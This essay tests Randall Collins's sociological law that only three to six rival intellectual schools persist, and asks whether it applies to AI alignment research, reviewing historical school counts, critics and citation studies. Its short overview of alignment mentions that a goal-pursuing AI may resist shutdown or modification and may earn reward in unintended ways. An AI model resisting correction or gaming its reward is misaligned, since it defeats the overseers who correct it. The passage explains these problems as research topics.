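# Limited attention and the small number of rival schools: testing Randall Collins's theory on AI alignment research

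## What the theory claims

*The Sociology of Philosophies* (1998) is a comparative history of intellectual life by the American sociologist Randall Collins. Collins traced who taught, befriended and argued with whom among the philosophers of Greece, China, India, Japan, the Islamic world and Europe, over more than two thousand years, and looked for patterns common to all of them. The book won the American Sociological Association's distinguished book prize, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *About Professor Collins*. One of the patterns is a number. Whenever a field is producing new ideas, Collins found, only a handful of rival schools carry on from one generation to the next, usually at least three and seldom more than six. He called this the law of small numbers. (Psychologists use the same name for an unrelated error, the belief that a small sample will closely resemble the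 population it comes from.)

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, follow dozens of lines of work and disagree about the basics of their problem. If Collins's law is right and applies to a field like this one, only a few of their current positions will still have adherents a generation from now. Which positions survive will depend partly on who meets whom, who trains whom and who funds the work. A funder deciding whether to support an unpopular approach would want to know that. But the law could hold for Stoics and Buddhists and fail for people who run experiments on language models, so we need to be exact about what it claims.

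### The law and its condition

Collins states the law early in his chapter on ancient Greece. Where intellectuals argue with one another, he writes, the number of active schools that keep finding successors beyond the first generation or two is "in the order of three to six". *Philosophical Thought and Its Existential Basis* (Lundberg, 2014) reports that Collins takes a generation to be about 33 years. A position must therefore keep finding successors for well over 33 years to count as a school, or for more than 66 on the stricter reading. This excludes a celebrated thinker without successful pupils, as well as a movement that draws large audiences for a decade and then disperses.

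This condition makes the law harder to test than the number alone suggests. In *Interaction Ritual Chains* (2004), Collins accepts that the number of rival positions in a field sometimes rises above six, but he claims that some lineages then break off until six or fewer remain. Counting ten positions today would therefore not refute the law. An observer would have to return a generation later and find all ten still recruiting.

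The number varies a little between Collins's works. The 1998 book gives three to six. In *On the Acrimoniousness of Intellectual Disputes*, Collins (2002) wrote that a thriving field typically has three or more recognisably different positions, "but rarely as many, it would appear, as six". A field with six lasting schools would be rare by that wording but ordinary by the book's. In *Interaction Ritual Chains* he returned to three to six, but applied the figure both to the chains of teachers and pupils that run side by side across generations and to the big names who stand for rival positions within a single generation, which he puts at about 35 years of working life. In a young field, big names are easier to count than chains, which take generations to form. But the claim about big names is also weaker, because three to six famous people can disagree without any of them founding a school.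 Since the figure is this loose, the difference between five schools and seven is too small to make much of.

### Attention space

Collins attributes the limit on the number of rival schools to scarce attention. He calls an intellectual field an attention space, meaning that its members have limited attention to give to the rival positions within it. Philosophers can keep track of who stands where in a few large quarrels at once, but not in thirty.

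The total number of positions the law permits depends on how fields are divided. Collins treats every discipline and specialty as a separate attention space. People who fail to win a place at the centre of a field often become specialists, applying somebody else's theory to a narrower subject. This creates smaller attention spaces with their own contests for leadership and their own local version of the law. A large science can therefore hold hundreds of positions without contradicting Collins.

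That is reasonable as sociology, but it also lets a defender of the law explain away nine lasting schools by saying that the field was really two fields. Anyone applying the law honestly has to draw the field's boundary before counting its schools. For alignment, it isn't obvious where to draw it. The field could be all of AI safety, alignment alone, or a specialty such as interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model.

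### Why a field needs at least two schools, and usually has three

According to Collins, intellectuals win attention by giving their colleagues something to argue about. People who merely settle a question, he says, take second place to people who open up new ones. A new position therefore becomes visible by denying something, so it needs an opponent worth denying. His example is the 1930s, when the existentialists and the logical positivists each practised the kind of philosophy that the other side thought most meaningless. Yet their best-known members, Martin Heidegger and Rudolf Carnap, came out of the same network of teachers.

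Once two positions oppose each other, anyone who rejects both can take a third, which Collins calls a plague on both houses. This is why three is the usual minimum, though *Interaction Ritual Chains* puts the absolute minimum for creative work at two. Collins argues that when a single school dominates, it has loyal pupils but no star pupils striking out in new directions, and the field stagnates.

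The lower bound of Collins's law is nearly true by definition. Collins thinks new ideas arise through opposition, and he offers the law only for fields that are producing new ideas. A field with one dominant school therefore counts as stagnant and falls outside the law, so it can never be a counterexample. The lower bound becomes an empirical claim only if someone measures creativity independently of the number of schools.

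### Why no more than about six

The upper bound is more surprising than the lower one, and readers have found it harder to follow. *The Law of Small Numbers* (2007), a blog post on the book, called the law one of the "least explained" points in the theory, though it said the reason for a minimum of three was more or less clear.

Collins attributes the limit on the number of schools to recruitment. A thinker needs allies to spread an idea among contemporaries, and pupils to carry it on afterwards. In Lundberg's summary, up to about six schools can each attract followers while remaining distinct and fairly united. Beyond that, there are too many positions for the available attention, so some find no disciples in the next generation and their lineages end. The number can also fall because someone combines several positions into one, or because a sceptic attacks all of them at once and comes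 to dominate the field.

Scarce attention would explain a limit of four or twelve schools as well as it explains a limit of six. Collins took the number six from his historical comparisons, not from any measurement of how many positions people can keep track of, so the case for it depends on how accurately he counted.

Collins uses Arthur Schopenhauer as an example of a philosopher excluded by the limit. Schopenhauer had every advantage the theory requires. He had studied with Fichte, and the circle around Goethe had sponsored him. But when he lectured in Berlin in 1820, Hegel was becoming the central figure of German Idealism, other Idealists held the remaining places, and Schopenhauer's philosophy of the will looked like one more variant on Fichte. Hardly anyone paid attention. In the 1850s and 1860s, a reaction against Hegel made room for Schopenhauer, and he gained a following that included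 Wagner and Nietzsche.

Collins says that fields often produce more good ideas than they have places for, so a school's disappearance is not evidence that it was wrong. But Schopenhauer had to live until a place came free, and Collins thinks most people in his position are not so lucky.

### How the parts connect

The law is one part of a wider theory that also covers meetings, teachers, rivals and money. Collins holds that when people gather, concentrate on the same thing and share a mood, they come away with solidarity, shared symbols and a store of confidence and drive that he calls emotional energy. He calls such a gathering an interaction ritual. It can be a lecture by an impressive teacher or a long night of argument among students. The best pupils take mainly this energy from a great teacher, along with a feel for which arguments are opening up, because a pupil who only repeats the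 teacher's doctrines remains a minor figure. Chains of teachers and pupils, or lineages, pass the energy on. Collins belongs to one himself, having studied at Berkeley with Herbert Blumer, who had finished teaching George Herbert Mead's lecture course after Mead died. Rivals also shape ideas, since each thinker works out a position against those that already hold attention. Money determines how many people can take part. Universities, monasteries, patrons and publishers let intellectuals make a living, and Collins calls them the material base. He argues that economic and political change affects ideas mostly by enlarging or shrinking that base. Emotional energy is the theory's weak point, because it is supposed to drive the competition for attention, yet Lundberg points out that Collins infers it and does not show it at work in actual meetings of philosophers.

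### AI alignment in brief

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what people intend, including systems more capable than the people in charge of them. Developers train modern systems by rewarding some outputs over others, rather than writing in goals line by line, so a system may learn to earn the reward in ways that nobody wanted. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), an online catalogue of research in the area, lists several deeper problems. Human values are complex and depend on context, so a small mistake in specifying them could have catastrophic results. A system pursuing a goal also has a reason to resist being shut down or modified, because either would interfere with the goal. Researchers call a system's readiness to accept correction corrigibility.

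AI alignment researchers work at AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind; nonprofits such as Redwood Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute; and university groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. A postdoctoral researcher at the Berkeley center wrote *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt (2025)* (2025), a classification of the field that begins with how to learn and specify human values.

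Alignment has no sharp boundary with the larger field of AI safety, which also includes work such as testing finished systems and keeping them secure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) devotes a chapter to assessing risk before discussing how to build trustworthy systems. Few researchers work on the subject, given how much public discussion it gets. Rough estimates put technical AI safety at about 600 full-time researchers in 2025, twice as many as in 2022.

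The field is also very young. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute was founded in 2000, under a different name and with the hope of building advanced AI itself. The Berkeley center opened in 2016 and the British institute in 2023. Even counting from 2000, the field is 26 years old in 2026, seven years short of one of Collins's 33-year generations.

### Agendas, camps and schools

People in alignment use words like "agenda", "approach", "camp" and "school" so loosely that any attempt to apply the law to them would be unreliable. Somebody who counts research projects will find dozens and conclude that Collins was wrong, while somebody who counts quarrels may find two or three and conclude that he was right.

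A research agenda, such as pragmatic interpretability, is a line of work with shared methods or aims. Researchers in pragmatic interpretability use fairly simple tools to examine or alter what happens inside a model. They apply these tools to concrete safety problems, such as detecting a hidden goal, without first trying to reverse-engineer the whole model. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) associates the agenda with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the philosopher David Chalmers and others. They work in different places and have no common leader, and an agenda does not require one, so it would be odd to call them a faction. The list also calls for some caution, because *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the written survey that goes with the catalogue, says that its compilers are specialists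 in almost none of the work and spent only about two hours on each entry.

A camp is a group that shares a view of the problem and has recognised opponents, but is too young to have proved itself a school. The most likely example is the group of researchers who hold that human values are fragile and that capable systems will resist correction by default. The catalogue labels these beliefs the "orthodox" view and presents them as one view among others. Opponents of the orthodox camp tend to think that developers can find and repair failures as they appear, using improved versions of their existing methods. The camps disagree about how hard the problem is and what would count as solving it, but these disagreements don't correspond neatly to the work researchers do. The catalogue connects 24 agendas to the problem of fragile values and six to corrigibility, and a researcher can work on any of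 them without accepting the orthodox view.

For the purposes of the law, a school is a position with its own leaders, followers and recognised opponents that keeps recruiting successors for more than one or two generations. Collins describes how philosophy in Hellenistic Greece settled for several centuries into four main schools: the Stoics, the Epicureans, the Aristotelians and Plato's Academy. They owned property and had steady funding, and their jibes at one another became part of each school's identity. No position in alignment research can have met that standard yet, however many followers it has, because the field is too young. At most the field has camps, and the law predicts how many of them will last.

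## How Collins counted schools, and what his critics say

In *Социология философий*, a Russian translation of his book's preface and introduction, Collins (2007) recalls working on some of the book's networks for more than 25 years. He chose philosophers because each of the world's civilisations has long had them, and because most specialised disciplines branched off from philosophy. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, the book covers seven philosophical communities, counting medieval and modern Europe separately.

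### From page counts to chains

Collins first counted the pages that standard histories of philosophy devote to each thinker, then used the counts to sort thinkers into major, secondary and minor figures. Lundberg calls this measure crude, but explains that it is meant to indicate how far a philosopher's ideas have reached later generations. According to The New York Review of Books, Collins used detailed scholarly works such as the Cambridge histories, and his lists include people whom only specialists have heard of.

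Collins used this method and found 136 major philosophers, 366 secondary ones and 2,152 minor ones. That makes about 500 in the top two ranks and 2,654 altogether, though Lundberg gives a total of 2,670.

Collins then drew the ties between these people in 56 charts. The lines show who taught or influenced whom, who were allies and who were opponents. Some lines do not stand for a meeting, such as the one for a posthumous conflict between Locke and Leibniz.

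For Greek thought between 600 BCE and 600 CE, Collins added a fourth rank, "dominant", above the major figures. In the results, which Lundberg reproduces, the eight dominant philosophers averaged 3.8 ties to predecessors and contemporaries and 4.0 to disciples. The 20 major figures averaged 2.0 and 2.2, the 68 secondary figures 1.3 and 1.0, and the 237 minor figures 0.7 and 0.4. Eminent philosophers also tended to know each other. Of the 28 people in the top two ranks, 18 had ties to someone else in those ranks.

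These figures imply that eminent philosophers came in bunches. The Greek period covers 36 generations, so its 28 eminent people average fewer than one per generation. Modern Europe had 19 major philosophers in the nine generations between 1600 and 1900, about two per generation. Collins holds that great thinkers appear at least in pairs, and if so, many Greek generations must have had none.

Collins arrived at a number of schools only in the last step, when he looked for chains connecting the notable figures of one generation with those of the next and counted how many ran side by side. The New York Review's example of a chain that lasted long enough to matter is the Scottish philosophers of common sense, from Thomas Reid, who died in 1796, to Mansel, who died in 1871. Unlike counting pages, counting schools requires a decision about which people belong together, and the totals of major and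 minor philosophers don't settle that.

### The counts

The table lists the rival positions in eight periods. Most of the groupings come from Collins's 2002 essay, but the first row is a tally from standard accounts of Greek philosophy. The Chinese and Indian lists of six are traditional.

| Period | Rival positions | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Greece, late fourth century BCE | Academy, Aristotelians, Megarians, Cyrenaics, school of Elis, Cynics, atomists | About 7 |
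| Hellenistic Greece | Academy, Aristotelians, Stoics, Epicureans | 4 |
| Ancient China | Confucians, Mohists, Taoists, Legalists, school of names, yin-yang school | 6 |
| Medieval India | The six darshanas: Nyaya, Vaisheshika, Samkhya, Yoga, Mimamsa, Vedanta | 6 |
| Baghdad, ninth century | Mu'tazilites, teachers of hadith | At least 2 |
| Islamic Spain, eleventh and twelfth centuries | Rationalist system-builders, traditionalist mystics | 2, or 4 if Muslims and Jews count separately |
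| Song China, eleventh century | Neo-Confucians, Su Shi's conservatives, Wang Anshi's reformers | At least 3 |
| Late medieval Europe | Thomists, Scotists, nominalists | 3 |

The low numbers for Baghdad and Song China may be too low, because Collins was writing about hostility between intellectuals and named the parties to particular quarrels. In Baghdad the quarrel began when the caliph tried, between 827 and 847, to impose the rationalist theology of the Mu'tazilites on the teachers of hadith, the traditions about Muhammad. A fuller list would include the philosophers around al-Kindi, who worked in the same city from Greek sources. In Song China the three factions argued over economic reform as well as philosophy, and Collins gives them as examples from "a small number of rival factions" without saying how many there were.

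Late medieval Europe is the easiest case to follow from beginning to end. The Thomists followed Thomas Aquinas, a Dominican friar who died in 1274 and used Aristotle's philosophy in the service of Christian theology. The Scotists followed John Duns Scotus, a Franciscan who died in 1308 and tried to explain what makes each individual thing unique. The nominalists, the best known of whom is William of Ockham, held that only individual things exist. On their view, "humanity" is a name we apply to many people, not an extra thing they all share.

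Collins writes that each school came to control its own universities and kept its opponents out of the curriculum and the professorships. The three schools criticised one another acutely, with very little effect. A change in how intellectuals could earn a living ended the stalemate. Courts began to support thinkers outside the universities, and new networks carried intellectual news between them. The humanists, and later the founders of modern science, worked from these new positions and made all three schools look archaic.

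The schools then met different fates. Scotus's name became the word "dunce", and Heidegger rediscovered his merits only centuries later. Francisco Suárez, a Spanish Jesuit, combined Thomism and Scotism in one system. Descartes carried Suárez's work on his travels, and Leibniz borrowed from it. Thomism returned under its own name after Pope Leo XIII made Aquinas the model for Catholic philosophy in 1879. Nominalism did not regain its place in the universities, but Hobbes and others outside them took up its central claim.

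Collins presents Suárez's system as a last effort by scholastics whom Bacon, Descartes and others were pushing aside. The dates don't fit this account well, because Suárez published his *Disputationes metaphysicae* in 1597, when Descartes was a year old.

This history supports the law only weakly. Three schools lasted for about nine generations, but three is well within the law's limit, so the case cannot show what happens when a field has too many. Their joint decline had nothing to do with crowding. The period was also not especially creative by Collins's own standards, since he uses later medieval scholasticism as a model of stagnation. The Hellenistic schools raise a similar difficulty, because Collins says their centuries of dispute produced some refinements but left the basic positions unchanged. The law is about fields that produce new ideas, yet some of the clearest examples of lasting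 schools come from periods when secure organisations were protecting old ones.

Greece after Socrates is a better test of the upper limit. Collins's chapter on Greece has a section on that generation's "small numbers crisis", according to the contents list at the bookseller Fishpond. After Socrates died in 399 BCE, his pupils founded the Academy at Athens and schools at Megara, Cyrene and Elis, and later writers traced the Cynics to another pupil, Antisthenes. The followers of Democritus, who thought everything consists of atoms and empty space, were still teaching. Aristotle opened his school in about 335.

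By the later third century BCE, the schools of Megara, Cyrene and Elis had disappeared. Epicurus had absorbed atomism into his own philosophy, and Zeno, who had studied with a Cynic, had founded the Stoics. The Cynics carried on, but without an organisation. That left the four main Hellenistic schools.

This is roughly what Collins would predict, but it took a long time. The schools of Megara, Cyrene and Elis each lasted about a century, or three generations, so they met his standard for a school before they died out. Around 300 BCE Greece therefore had perhaps seven schools that had proved able to reproduce themselves, or five without the loosely organised Cynics and atomists.

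Treating the deaths as evidence is also a problem, because schools die in uncrowded fields too, as the medieval case shows. To show that a limit on attention killed the school of Elis, Collins would need to show that schools die faster when there are more than six, and one crowded period in Greece isn't enough to establish a rate.

### Histories of philosophy as evidence

Collins relied on histories of philosophy to decide which philosophers mattered, and those histories had already simplified the past. Fuller (2000), in *In Search of an Alternative Sociology of Philosophy*, calls their account "relatively airbrushed" and thinks Collins accepted it too readily. The histories date from the twentieth century, when academics were turning philosophy into a specialised profession and disagreeing about its boundaries with other disciplines. Historians trained in that profession tend to look for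 predecessors who resemble modern philosophers.

Fuller's main example is ethics and politics. In *Reflexivity and social embeddedness in the history of ethical philosophies*, Collins (2000) argues that ethical philosophies develop in a very different pattern from metaphysics and the theory of knowledge, although lay audiences care most about ethics. Fuller replies that many great philosophers regarded their ethics as the main purpose of their work, and that some may have used metaphysics to say politically dangerous things safely. In *Social Epistemology*, Fuller (2000) adds that Collins's book hardly mentions Machiavelli, whose concerns came from law, politics and ethics.

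If Fuller is right, Collins has missed some positions. More seriously, the small number of schools might reflect the limited attention of historians and their readers, and be weak evidence about the attention of philosophers. A historian has to divide a century of argument into chapters that a reader can follow, and three to six schools is a convenient number of chapters. Using long, scholarly histories reduces the risk that Collins overlooked individual people, but not the risk that he inherited somebody else's way of grouping them.

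The simplifying began much earlier for ancient Greece. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Ancient Philosophers* discusses a statistical survey by Goulet, who found that the surviving texts represent the ancient schools very unevenly and concluded that this was no accident. The Neoplatonists, the last remaining school, played an important part in choosing which texts to preserve and had little reason to pass on their rivals' works. Collins therefore identified the winning schools from a record that the winners had helped to shape. This bias probably affects the page counts more than the number of schools, because we still know the names of many rival schools.

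The ties Collins draws between philosophers have a similar weakness. Gilbert (2016), in *Elias and the Sociology of Ideas*, examines the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard, whom Collins connects to the German philosopher Friedrich Schelling. Kierkegaard attended Schelling's lectures, but they disappointed him, and there is no evidence that he sought a personal conversation with Schelling. Many of the fragments that open his first major work, *Either/Or*, began as notes from his early twenties, and other parts as drafts for Copenhagen journals and newspapers. His real intellectual surroundings were therefore Danish, and included Johan Ludvig Heiberg, a critic who tried to popularise Hegel, and Bishop Mynster, who argued with Heiberg about whether Hegel's ideas could settle theological disputes.

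Gilbert says that Collins cannot recognise this circle's importance because his method counts only canonical philosophers as powerful contacts. This slightly overstates the problem, since Collins charted more than two thousand minor figures. But even the minor figures in a standard history are people a historian of philosophy chose to mention, and a theatre director or a bishop in a small country can easily be left out. When that happens, a famous neighbour like Schelling will seem more important than he was.

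### Reputation and creativity

Collins measures creativity by how far a thinker's ideas travel across generations. This makes it hard to tell an inventive philosopher from a well-remembered one, which limits what the Greek data can prove. Pupils preserve and spread their teacher's ideas, so a philosopher with four notable pupils will usually get more pages than an equally inventive one with none. So it is unsurprising that the dominant philosophers had the most disciples.

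Lundberg points out that Collins's theory requires early contacts to cause later achievement, and that contacts among people who are already well known cannot establish this. Philosophers' ties to their teachers are more informative, because people usually meet their teachers before they become famous. But biographers have tried harder to find out who taught Aristotle than who taught a minor Cynic, and Collins admits, in a passage about embittered intellectuals, that we "rarely undertake biographies of the unsuccessful". A fairer test would follow all the pupils of a great teacher, including those who achieved nothing.

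Some of the rankings also look strange to philosophers. The New York Review's critic was surprised to find Herbert Spencer among the major figures, since experts never took Spencer seriously. He would have preferred G. E. Moore. He also thought Giambattista Vico and Bernard Bolzano deserved better than secondary rank. Vico worked in Naples and Bolzano in Prague, each without anyone of equal stature to argue with, so promoting them would add two isolated thinkers to the rank where Collins expects well-connected ones. Still, the critic found the rankings reasonable overall, with few significant exceptions.

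In his defence, Collins argues that greatness can only be judged across generations. The winners and losers of an intellectual contest become clear once we can see whose ideas later thinkers took up. He does not think this reduces reputation to power. In the preface, he argues that intellectuals construct eminence socially, by a process that does justice to the inner life of their field, and that we can accept this without believing in eternal standards of merit.

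This is a good defence of the law as a claim about survival, because a school lasts when people carry its ideas on, and that is what Collins measured. It is less help in judging which schools deserved to last. An alignment funder has to care about both questions, and Collins's data bear only on the first.

The same reviewer also complained more generally that Collins leaves out the content of the ideas. Russell and Moore attacked the idealists because they thought idealism was false, and would not have attacked just any prominent doctrine to get noticed. Collins answered such critics in 2002. He said that philosophers and historians of philosophy who review sociology tend to "overplay the privileged status of their own viewpoint", and that no discipline has the only valid viewpoint. That is fair, but a sociologist who counts schools cannot ignore content entirely, because somebody has to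 decide whether two groups hold different positions.

### Where one school ends

The New York Review suggests that the upper limit of six came from the traditional classifications of Indian and Chinese philosophy, which each list six classical schools. If so, the number partly reflects how earlier scholars preferred to classify schools.

The historian Sima Tan drew up the Chinese list in the second century BCE, after the main period of debate between the schools had ended. He grouped thinkers by doctrine, whether or not they had belonged to an organised school. The Confucians and Mohists had teachers and disciples who identified with a founder, but it is much less clear that the Legalists did.

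The Indian list of six schools includes only those that accepted the authority of the Vedas, the oldest Hindu scriptures. Adding the Buddhists and Jains, who argued with the Hindu schools for centuries, gives eight. But Nyaya and Vaisheshika eventually merged, and Samkhya and Yoga share most of their metaphysics, so one could also count the Hindu schools as four. A critic of Collins could choose eight and a supporter could choose four or six without either making an obvious mistake.

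Even the number of medieval schools depends on how historians group them. Historians sometimes put the Thomists and Scotists together as followers of the "old way", in opposition to the nominalists' "modern way", which leaves two schools. Others get five by separating out the followers of Albert the Great, who had their own institutions at Cologne in the fifteenth century, and the Augustinian friars, whose order adopted the teaching of Giles of Rome in 1287.

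The problem of drawing the field's boundary recurs in modern philosophy. Collins says that in the early twentieth century the Neo-Kantians, Idealists, evolutionists and vitalists gave way to phenomenologists, logical positivists and ordinary-language philosophers. This takes the field from four positions to three. But he does not mention the Marxists, the pragmatists or the revived Thomists, all of whom had teachers, pupils and journals. Including them brings the later total to six. The New York Review points out that a single country usually had no more than three positions, and that British philosophers barely noticed the phenomenology that absorbed the French. If Britain and France were separate attention spaces, each could have had its own three to six schools.

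These alternatives change the count by a factor of about two. Even an unsympathetic critic would struggle to find 20 lasting schools in ancient Greece or medieval India, so the historical record supports the looser claim that long-lived rival schools are few. But it doesn't establish whether the limit is five or nine, and it provides little evidence about why there is a limit. Goodman (2001), in *What Collins's The Sociology of Philosophies says about sociological theory*, finds Collins's account of conflict valuable but his treatment of emotion vague. Lundberg notes that rival sociologists, such as Pierre Bourdieu, can explain competition between philosophers equally well without the law.

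### What would have counted against the law

When a notable thinker seems to have worked alone, Collins either looks for ties that others have overlooked, as he does with the logician Gottlob Frege, or suggests that the record is too poor to show them, as with the ninth-century philosopher Eriugena. Both explanations are plausible, and Collins devotes an appendix to the incompleteness of the historical record. But if he can count any tie he finds as support for his theory and attribute a missing tie to gaps in the record, isolated thinkers can hardly ever be evidence against it.

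Philosophy since the Second World War is a bigger test. Universities expanded enormously, specialities multiplied, and far more people than ever before were paid to produce philosophy. One might expect more schools to survive as a result, and a large number of lasting schools would be a serious problem for the law. Collins regards the period as relatively unproductive, because philosophy has lost the central disputes that used to focus philosophers' attention. The law covers only creative fields, so on his view it doesn't apply to this period.

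Collins may be right that post-war philosophy is stagnant. But if greatness can only be judged across generations, it is too early to tell, and he can't consistently apply that standard and call the period stagnant.

A researcher could still refute the law by deciding in advance how to bound a field, tell its schools apart and judge its creativity, and then finding ten schools that last. Collins did not set up his historical comparison this way, so the periods in his book are more useful for suggesting the law than for testing it.

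Collins's theory could be tested further on new cases, and he names several that he left out: Korea, Tibet, most of Russia, and China after the sixteenth century. In the preface to the Russian edition, he sketches a Russian case, the literary theorists known as the Russian Formalists. A society for the study of poetic language in St Petersburg competed with the Moscow Linguistic Circle, and a Leningrad group that included Mikhail Bakhtin later opposed the formalists. Collins concludes that his model of rival groups seems to apply here too. However, he chose the example knowing that these groups had become famous. The rivalry also took place between about 1900 and 1930, less than one of his generations, which is too short to show how many schools would have lasted.

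## Tests of the attention limit on modern research

Databases of scientific papers record which earlier papers each new one cites, so a sociologist can study attention without relying on a historian to judge who mattered. Citations are an imperfect measure, because people also cite work to please a friend or to signal their topic. But they come from the researchers themselves, and the databases include forgotten papers as well as famous ones. These studies give good evidence that attention is scarce, and some evidence that newcomers crowd out the people already in a field. They give much less evidence about whether the limit is anywhere near six schools.

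### Large fields and their most-cited papers

In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) analysed 1.8 billion citations among about 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014. Their database sorts papers into 241 subjects. They asked whether citation patterns differ in years when more papers are published in a subject.

"Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science" compares each subject's 50 most-cited papers in one year with its list for the next. The correlation between the two lists equals 1 when the order stays the same. It is about 0.25 in a subject that publishes 1,000 papers a year, so the ranking changes a great deal, and 0.74 in one that publishes 100,000. Citations also become more concentrated as a subject publishes more papers. When electrical engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the top 1% received 8.6% of the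 citations and the bottom half received 43.7%. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1% received 16.7% and the bottom half a little over 20%.

Chu and Evans explain this much as Collins would. Overloaded readers can't consider every new idea on its merits, so they judge new work by its relation to papers they already know, and authors learn to present their work that way. When many new ideas arrive at once, they compete for attention and none gathers a following. Among papers published in 1980 in a subject with 1,000 papers a year, those that ever reached the top 0.1% typically took nine years to get there. In the largest subjects, they took less than one year. Chu and Evans infer that an idea can no longer become established in a large field by spreading gradually from reader to reader.

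In their *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans consider another explanation, that growth and concentration both result from a field's maturing. A young field might try several directions, settle on a fruitful one and grow because of it. They find, however, that size has an effect beyond that of time, and that even veteran scholars cite the famous papers more as their field grows. I would expect veterans to keep their old habits if training alone explained what they cite, so this favours the attention explanation, but Chu and Evans accept that they cannot rule out other causes.

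A stable list of famous papers also doesn't show that a field has few schools. A 1976 paper on a method for measuring protein has been the most-cited article in molecular biology every year since 1982. Biologists of any school can cite it, so a field's 50 most-cited papers could stay the same whether it had two schools or twenty. New techniques can also sometimes spread despite the limit on attention. A blog post on the research, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), gives the gene-editing tool CRISPR and deep learning as examples of advances that spread fast because small laboratories could check them for themselves. If that is right, scarce attention should limit theories most, and theories are what the philosophers Collins studied produced.

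More recently, Wang, Huang and Bu (2025) also report concentration in *The Growing Divide in Scientific Attention*, with a small group of prominent researchers receiving a growing share of attention across millions of publications. But work can lose its readers without crowding. *Why do some papers keep getting cited, and most don't?* (2026) describes a model in which communities of authors drift from topic to topic and cite work close to their current topic. Old papers lose citations because the community has moved on, and a neglected paper can gain them again if a community later drifts towards it. The model reproduces such revivals in science, law and patents. Schopenhauer's late fame would fit this account about as well as it fits Collins's.

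### Soviet mathematicians in America

A better test of crowding would be a large, sudden influx of able people into a field, for reasons unrelated to the field. The collapse of the Soviet Union brought such an influx to American mathematics. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran (2012) identified 1,051 Soviet mathematicians who emigrated, 336 of them to the United States, and followed 29,392 American mathematicians who were already active.

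Soviet mathematicians had worked in isolation for decades and had different specialities from the Americans. In the late 1980s they published 1.4 papers for every American paper on integral equations, but only 0.06 for every American paper in statistics. The arrival of Soviet mathematicians therefore affected some Americans far more than others, and hardly anyone had chosen a speciality in the 1970s expecting the Soviet Union to fall.

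Borjas and Doran measured how closely each American's earlier work matched the Soviet pattern, then compared output before and after 1992. On their main measure, a mathematician with a perfect match lost about 0.13 papers a year relative to one with no correlation. That adds up to 2.2 papers between 1992 and 2008, about a third of the 6.8 that the average American published in those years. Few people came close to a perfect match, so the usual loss was smaller. The highest correlation among the ten most prolific Americans was 0.63.

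The expected number of papers in the top tenth by citations also fell by about a fifth among the quarter of American mathematicians whose fields overlapped most with Soviet ones. Americans who wrote papers with the newcomers did not show this decline, though they may have been unusual to begin with. Mathematicians early in their careers were the most likely to stop publishing.

The effects also reached the next generation, which matters more for Collins's theory. After 1992, students of American supervisors with a perfect correlation published about 0.4 fewer papers a year than students of supervisors with no correlation. Students of the Soviet émigrés published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students. Crowding can therefore weaken one lineage while another gains.

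Total output hardly changed. Borjas and Doran used earlier careers to predict that the Americans would publish 9,482 papers a year between 1992 and 1999. The Americans actually published 8,875 and the émigrés added 371, for a total of about 9,245, which is not significantly different from the prediction. Mathematics seems to have had a roughly fixed number of places.

But the number of places in mathematics depends partly on the number of jobs. Doctoral departments had 6,008 full-time faculty with doctorates in 1990–91 and only 6,147 four years later. Harvard's president and the chair of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help absorb the newcomers, and every one refused. Borjas and Doran mention the limited attention of a field's leaders as another source of crowding. They also compared countries and concluded that competition for publication mattered as well as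 competition for jobs. That finding bears more directly on attention, although money can buy more journal pages, just as it can fund more jobs.

The Americans who lost out were also doing the same kind of mathematics as the newcomers. Collins's law is about rival positions, and he thinks opponents help each other get noticed. The displaced Americans were in much the same situation as Schopenhauer in 1820. Their experience shows that similar work gets crowded out, but a seventh school that denied what the other six believed might fare better.

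### Schools of thought in management research

Upham, Rosenkopf and Ungar (2010), in *Positioning Knowledge*, studied groups directly. They searched 113,014 articles, published in 41 management journals from 1956 to 2002, for clusters with similar bibliographies, which they called schools of thought. In the 2005 working paper that preceded the published article, about 44% of articles belonged to a cluster.

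Upham and colleagues found that articles inside a cluster received about 15 more citations than articles outside, after adjusting for journal, year, bibliography length and co-authorship. About 70% of the articles outside had no citations, compared with 20% of those inside. The advantage disappeared when they assigned articles to clusters at random, so it depended on the actual groupings. The most successful articles were some way from the centre of their cluster and combined its usual sources with less familiar ones. Collins says something similar about the best pupils of great teachers.

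Computer science shows a similar advantage. *Innovating knowledge communities* (Upham, Rosenkopf and Ungar, 2009) found that the 44% of papers inside cohesive communities received 57% of the citations. On average, a paper inside a community received about 1.7 times as many citations as one outside.

Researchers who belong to a group clearly get more attention, although better researchers may be more likely to join one. But these clusters are not schools in Collins's sense, because an article can belong to one without its author having a teacher, a pupil or an opponent there. Rivals can even end up in the same cluster, since people who argue about the same books also cite them.

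### Why clustering cannot settle the number

Counting the clusters a program finds in a field won't establish how many schools it has, because the count depends on thresholds the researchers choose. Upham and colleagues' program, for example, leaves out any article that is not similar enough to a cluster and discards clusters below a minimum size. If the researchers require greater similarity, a broad school may split into several narrow ones, and if they raise the minimum size, small schools drop out of the count.

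The groups found in a map of philosophy also depend on which articles are included. *An argument for scale in (computational) intellectual history* links articles in analytic philosophy that cite the same sources, then groups them with the Louvain algorithm, a popular clustering method. It varies the number of citations an article needs for inclusion, from 100 down to zero. The algorithm groups the most-cited articles quite differently when they are mapped alone than when the whole literature is included. This is a problem for Collins, because he inferred the structure of philosophy largely from its most eminent members.

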